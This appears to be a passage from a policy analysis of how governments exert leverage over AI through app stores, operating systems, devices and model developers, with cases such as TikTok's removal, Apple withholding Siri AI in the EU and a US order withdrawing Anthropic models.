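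The removal stopped new downloads and updates, but people who already had the app could keep it. In February TikTok let Android owners install it from its own website. iPhone owners couldn't do this because Apple doesn't allow such downloads in the United States, so Apple's tighter control made the ban more effective on iPhones. Google has since made plans to tighten its own control. Starting in September 2026 in some countries outside the EU, certified Android phones will install only apps from developers whose identity Google has verified, according to the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*.

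Apple and Google have also done what the administration wanted when the law did not require it. When Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, he told the Justice Department not to enforce the TikTok ban. Apple and Google restored the app on 13 February after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not face penalties, although the law still prohibited them from distributing it. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers, because the attorney general asked it to, without a court order. A government that can get an app removed by asking has considerable leverage, but citizens have less protection against its misuse.

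Apple and Google have been less willing to act against AI apps. In January 2026 users of X were using Grok to make sexualised images of women and children. Three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores, but both companies left the apps up. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X. On 14 January X said Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The governments that acted against the developer directly seem to have achieved more than the senators who went through the stores.

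Removing the apps would also have left Grok available on its website and in Tesla's cars, where Musk's company controls the software. Neither Apple nor Google can remove Grok from a Tesla, and an AI developer with its own devices could avoid app-store removal on a larger scale.

Several American states have given the owners of app stores and operating systems a permanent role in determining users' ages. In March 2025, Utah passed a law requiring app stores to check users' ages and get a parent's consent before a child downloads an app. Texas and Louisiana passed similar laws, but a federal judge blocked the Texas law that December, comparing it to making every bookshop check its customers' ages at the door. From January 2027, California will require the company that controls a device's operating system to ask for the user's age during device setup and pass an age bracket to apps.

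Meta lobbied for the app store laws, which would leave most of the work of checking ages to Apple and Google, and Apple lobbied against them. A company that owned the assistant, the store and the operating system would have to do that work itself. If OpenAI released a phone with its own operating system, for example, it would have to do California's age checks instead of getting the results from Apple. OpenAI's speaker might not be covered, because the California law applies to phones, computers and other general-purpose devices.

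### Few firms and visible products

Having fewer companies to regulate doesn't necessarily make them easier to control. For most of the twentieth century, AT&T owned America's long-distance telephone network, most of its local lines, the factories that made the phones and the laboratory that invented much of the technology. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recounts how AT&T withheld inventions such as the answering machine and the speakerphone, fearing they would hurt its business. In 1956 the company settled an antitrust suit by agreeing to license more than 7,800 patents for free. Economists later found that the licensing raised follow-on innovation outside telecommunications by 15%.

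The government released a large share of the country's communications technology with a single suit against AT&T. But the suit took seven years, and AT&T kept its equipment factories, which the Justice Department had wanted it to sell. The Defense Department depended on AT&T and had argued against the sale. An AI developer whose products the armed forces use may have similar protection, whether or not it makes devices.

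Regulators also rely on outsiders to tell them what a company is doing. The Android order already leaves more of the checking to officials, and Wolters Kluwer questions whether the European Commission has the capacity to do it. If an integrated company admits no rivals to its devices, no outsider is in a position to report problems.

Owning a device makes some of a company's conduct easier to see. Hamburg's investigators could take Meta's glasses apart and test when they recorded, though they couldn't read most of the traffic to Meta's servers. Such inspection is much more useful to an authority concerned with privacy than to one concerned that a model could help someone attack a power grid, because the model runs in a data centre and has the same abilities whether people reach it through glasses or a website.

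### What a developer gains from its own device

An AI developer that reaches people through phones has to follow the phone makers' rules. In November 2025, for example, Apple began requiring apps to get permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI. OpenAI has to comply on the iPhone, but it will write the rules for its own speaker.

Marciniak calls this kind of rule-making private governance. In his account, it threatens people's rights most when a service is important to everyday life, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and people can't get them properly reviewed. Phone operating systems clearly meet the first two conditions. A new speaker meets neither, so at first OpenAI would escape some of Apple's power without gaining much of its own. Most of its users would still reach ChatGPT on phones, under Apple's and Google's rules. That would change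 only if its devices began to replace phones.

Devices also collect data that governments want. After a man died at a house in Arkansas in 2015, police asked Amazon for recordings from the owner's Echo speaker. Amazon fought the request in court but handed over the recordings when the owner, who was the suspect, agreed. Prosecutors later dropped the case. A company with microphones in millions of homes will receive more such requests and have to decide which to resist.

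A company can also design its product so that it has no readable data to hand over. Apple offered an option that encrypted people's online backups so that even Apple couldn't read them. In February 2025 it withdrew the option in Britain, after press reports that the government had secretly ordered it to build a way in. The withdrawal gave the government part of what it wanted, because British police can now get more people's backups with a warrant. But Apple also seems to have had some leverage, because it gave up a feature instead of obeying.

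### Siri in the European Union

Siri AI is the most important case so far of a device maker withholding AI. Apple presented the assistant on 8 June 2026 and announced the same day that the next iPhone and iPad software in the EU would not include it. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), EU users would go without the app for returning to past conversations, the new writing tools and the Siri mode in the camera. They also wouldn't get Siri AI on the Apple Watch, which needs an iPhone that has it. EU developers couldn't test their iPhone apps with it. EU users could still use Siri AI on Macs and the Vision Pro headset. Lefebvre's *Siri AI en Europe* (2026) explains that the DMA's gatekeeper duties don't cover those devices' systems.

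Apple objects that the DMA would make it give rival assistants control of other apps and access to personal data as soon as Siri AI launched. An assistant could then send messages, make purchases and change files without the user's continuing control, and Apple says security researchers have shown that AI systems can be hijacked to steal passwords and photos. Apple proposed to go ahead with Siri AI while introducing, over 18 months, an intermediary for rivals called the Trusted System Agent. According to Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026), the proposal would also have limited the data that assistants could reach. Apple says the Commission rejected everything it suggested.

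The European Commission treats this as a request for an exemption, which it says would have been illegal and might have entrenched Apple in a new market. Chan reports that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, compared the request to asking a police officer to exempt a driver from the speed limit. Like Apple, the Commission claims to be defending users' security. In a statement quoted by 9to5Mac (2026), Regnier said Apple had failed to develop a way of giving rivals access that met the EU's privacy and security standards.

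Both accounts describe a period of about 18 months in which Siri AI would have been available but rivals would not yet have had equal access. The two sides' public statements leave unclear whether the Trusted System Agent, once finished, would have satisfied the law.

The Commission had good reason to worry about the delay. In the search-engine experiment, many people kept Bing after a brief trial only because they never got round to changing back. An assistant that had 18 months to learn its owner's habits would probably be harder to displace. Apple's security concern is also real, but attackers can try to hijack Siri AI too, and Apple was willing to release it in other countries. Apple objects to giving other companies' assistants the same access.

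Some commentators doubt that the DMA was the main reason for the delay. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) calls the DMA a pretext. It argues that Siri AI was unfinished and lacked many languages, and that Apple could have launched it in Europe without some features, as Google does with Gemini. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reports that Mark Gurman of Bloomberg sees the delay as an attempt to pressure Brussels. These explanations could both be true, since a company loses little by withholding an unfinished product while it bargains.

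Relations have since improved. On 30 June Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, held a video call with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, and an EU spokesperson called it a "constructive exchange". In early October Gurman still thought Europeans would have to wait at least about five more months. By the end of October Apple was also calling the talks constructive. mobiFlip reported on 2 November that a German journalist had heard at an Apple event that the prospects were better than Apple's public wording suggested. The site guessed that Siri AI would arrive in the spring of 2027, but Apple had not yet given a date. EU customers were also going to miss HomeView, a new Apple home device.

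Neither side has clearly won. The Commission hasn't granted the exemption, and Apple hasn't opened the iPhone's new features to rivals. While Siri AI is absent from Europe, Apple has less to share under Article 6(7), so ChatGPT and Gemini don't get the same capabilities on European iPhones. Withholding Siri AI therefore hurts Apple less, since no competitor can overtake Siri there through better access.

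*The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google's Integration of Gemini*, a post on Apple commentator John Gruber's blog Daring Fireball, argues that withdrawing Gemini's special features in Europe would also be Google's easiest way to comply. That is true legally, but Google would have to take away features people already use, whereas Apple only had to withhold features people hadn't had yet.

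Apple's position is likely to weaken. According to PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*, the EU has more than 450 million people, and Apple makes nearly 27% of its sales in the region it calls Europe, which also includes Britain, the Middle East, Africa and India. So far Europeans have been able to buy the same iPhone with an older Siri, and Apple has probably lost few sales. But according to MacRumors (2026), a November test version of the iPhone software added daily limits on Siri AI and paid upgrades, so Apple may soon lose subscriptions too. Rival assistants are also due to gain much deeper access to Android in August 2027. Scott Morton expects Apple will not want to wait long. W in the condition above is therefore rising.

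The Siri case could still encourage other companies to delay or withhold products in the EU. Markeviciute (2026) writes that a growing number of technology companies are doing this, and that Siri AI has turned the DMA into a consumer issue. The Commission replies that the benefits of its rules outweigh the risk of retaliation, and that opposition to the GDPR caused no severe economic harm.

Companies don't need devices to withhold AI, however. In July 2024 Meta declined to release a new Llama model in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, and a developer with no devices could have done the same. Apple has an advantage because it could withhold the assistant and still sell the phone.

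A device maker can't always choose whether to release an AI feature in a country. Engadget's *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* reports that Siri AI won't be available in China at all. China requires companies to get approval before offering generative AI to the public, so the government can withhold permission. The new Siri is also unavailable in the EU, but there Apple made the decision itself.

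### Orders aimed at the model

Governments can act faster when they go to a model's developer. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Earlier in June, a presidential order had set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release, and had stated that it created no licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

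| Where the government acted | Case | What happened | What it didn't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | United States and Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic withdrew two models for 19 days | Anthropic's older models, other developers' models |
| Online service | Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 | OpenAI shut out Italian users for four weeks, then added age checks and privacy controls | people who disguised their location |
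| App store | United States and TikTok, 2025 | Apple and Google removed the app for 26 days | people who already had it |
| Operating system | EU and Siri AI, 2026 | Apple kept it off iPhones and iPads | Macs and the Vision Pro |
| Device | Indonesia and the iPhone 16, 2024–25 | Apple promised investment and then began sales | phones that travellers brought home |

If Anthropic had already sold ten million speakers that ran on Claude, the order would have worked the same way, because Anthropic could have switched off the two models in its data centres. The speakers would have kept working with an older model. Their owners might have complained, and the government might have hesitated if the speakers had stopped working altogether. But so many people and businesses use Claude through apps that ten million speakers would have added only modestly to the political backlash.

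Device ownership would matter more if the model ran on the device itself. Anthropic would then have had to remove it with a software update, and a speaker that stayed offline would have kept it. But the best models today are far too large to run on a speaker or phone. Governments also already face this problem with open models, which anyone can download and keep.

If American AI developers start selling devices, importing countries should gain some leverage over them, while the United States would gain little. The US government can already act directly against Anthropic because Anthropic is American. Indonesia and Italy can only restrict what a foreign company does within their borders, and a company that ships goods there has more to lose. To use this leverage, a country would have to be willing to go without the product, which is easier if a good substitute is available.

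### Competition against safety

The EU wants several companies' assistants to have deep access to phones to increase competition. People who worry about the safety of AI agents may want as few companies as possible to have that access. Szczepanski (2026), in *Siri AI*, points out that lawmakers designed the Digital Markets Act before AI agents could use people's personal data to act for them.

The strongest argument for closed access is that one company can see the whole device and is answerable when something goes wrong. It can test one agent thoroughly and fix a flaw on every device at once. It is also under less pressure to release an agent early to beat a competitor. If ten companies compete to offer the most capable assistant, the most reckless may push the others to move faster, and the government has to investigate all of them. AT&T is an encouraging precedent in one respect, since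 the government needed only one settlement to change how a whole industry used its technology.

The best case for open access is that closed access lets one company regulate its own competitors in private. The company can reject an assistant as dangerous when its real objection is that people prefer that assistant to its own. A government that relies on the company's judgement also comes to depend on the company, as the Defense Department did on AT&T. Competition also weakens a company's threat to withdraw. If Europeans could give ChatGPT full access to their iPhones, they would miss Siri AI much less, and Apple would have less bargaining power.

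A simple calculation suggests that open access doesn't have to mean more danger. Suppose each assistant has a 5% chance a year of a flaw that lets attackers control its users' phones. If everyone uses the same assistant, there is a 5% chance that attackers can reach everyone. If people divide evenly among ten assistants whose flaws are unrelated, there is a 40% chance that attackers can reach somebody, but they can usually reach only a tenth of users. The average number of people exposed is the same in both cases, but with ten assistants attackers are extremely unlikely to be able to reach everyone.

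Open access is worse on this calculation if newcomers are more careless. If nine of the ten assistants each had a 10% chance of a flaw, the average share of people exposed would rise from 5% to 9.5%. It is also worse if people give several assistants full access at once. The benefit of variety shrinks if the assistants share weaknesses. Corrigan warns that a few American companies building nearly identical models could create a "digital monoculture" with common vulnerabilities and blind spots. Siri AI is built on Google's Gemini models, so the assistants that come with almost every phone may already share some flaws.

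The two aims conflict less if somebody other than the phone maker decides which assistants are safe. The EU has let Google certify rivals for the riskiest Android features, so a competitor still makes much of the judgement. A public authority could instead set the test, apply it to Gemini and Siri as well as their rivals, and publish its reasons when an assistant fails. Apple could then no longer claim that it must admit everyone or no one, and a government could remove a dangerous assistant from every phone without asking phone makers to judge their own competitors. The authority would need engineers who understand these systems as well as Apple's and Google's do. Until governments hire such engineers, they will have to rely on what the phone makers tell them.
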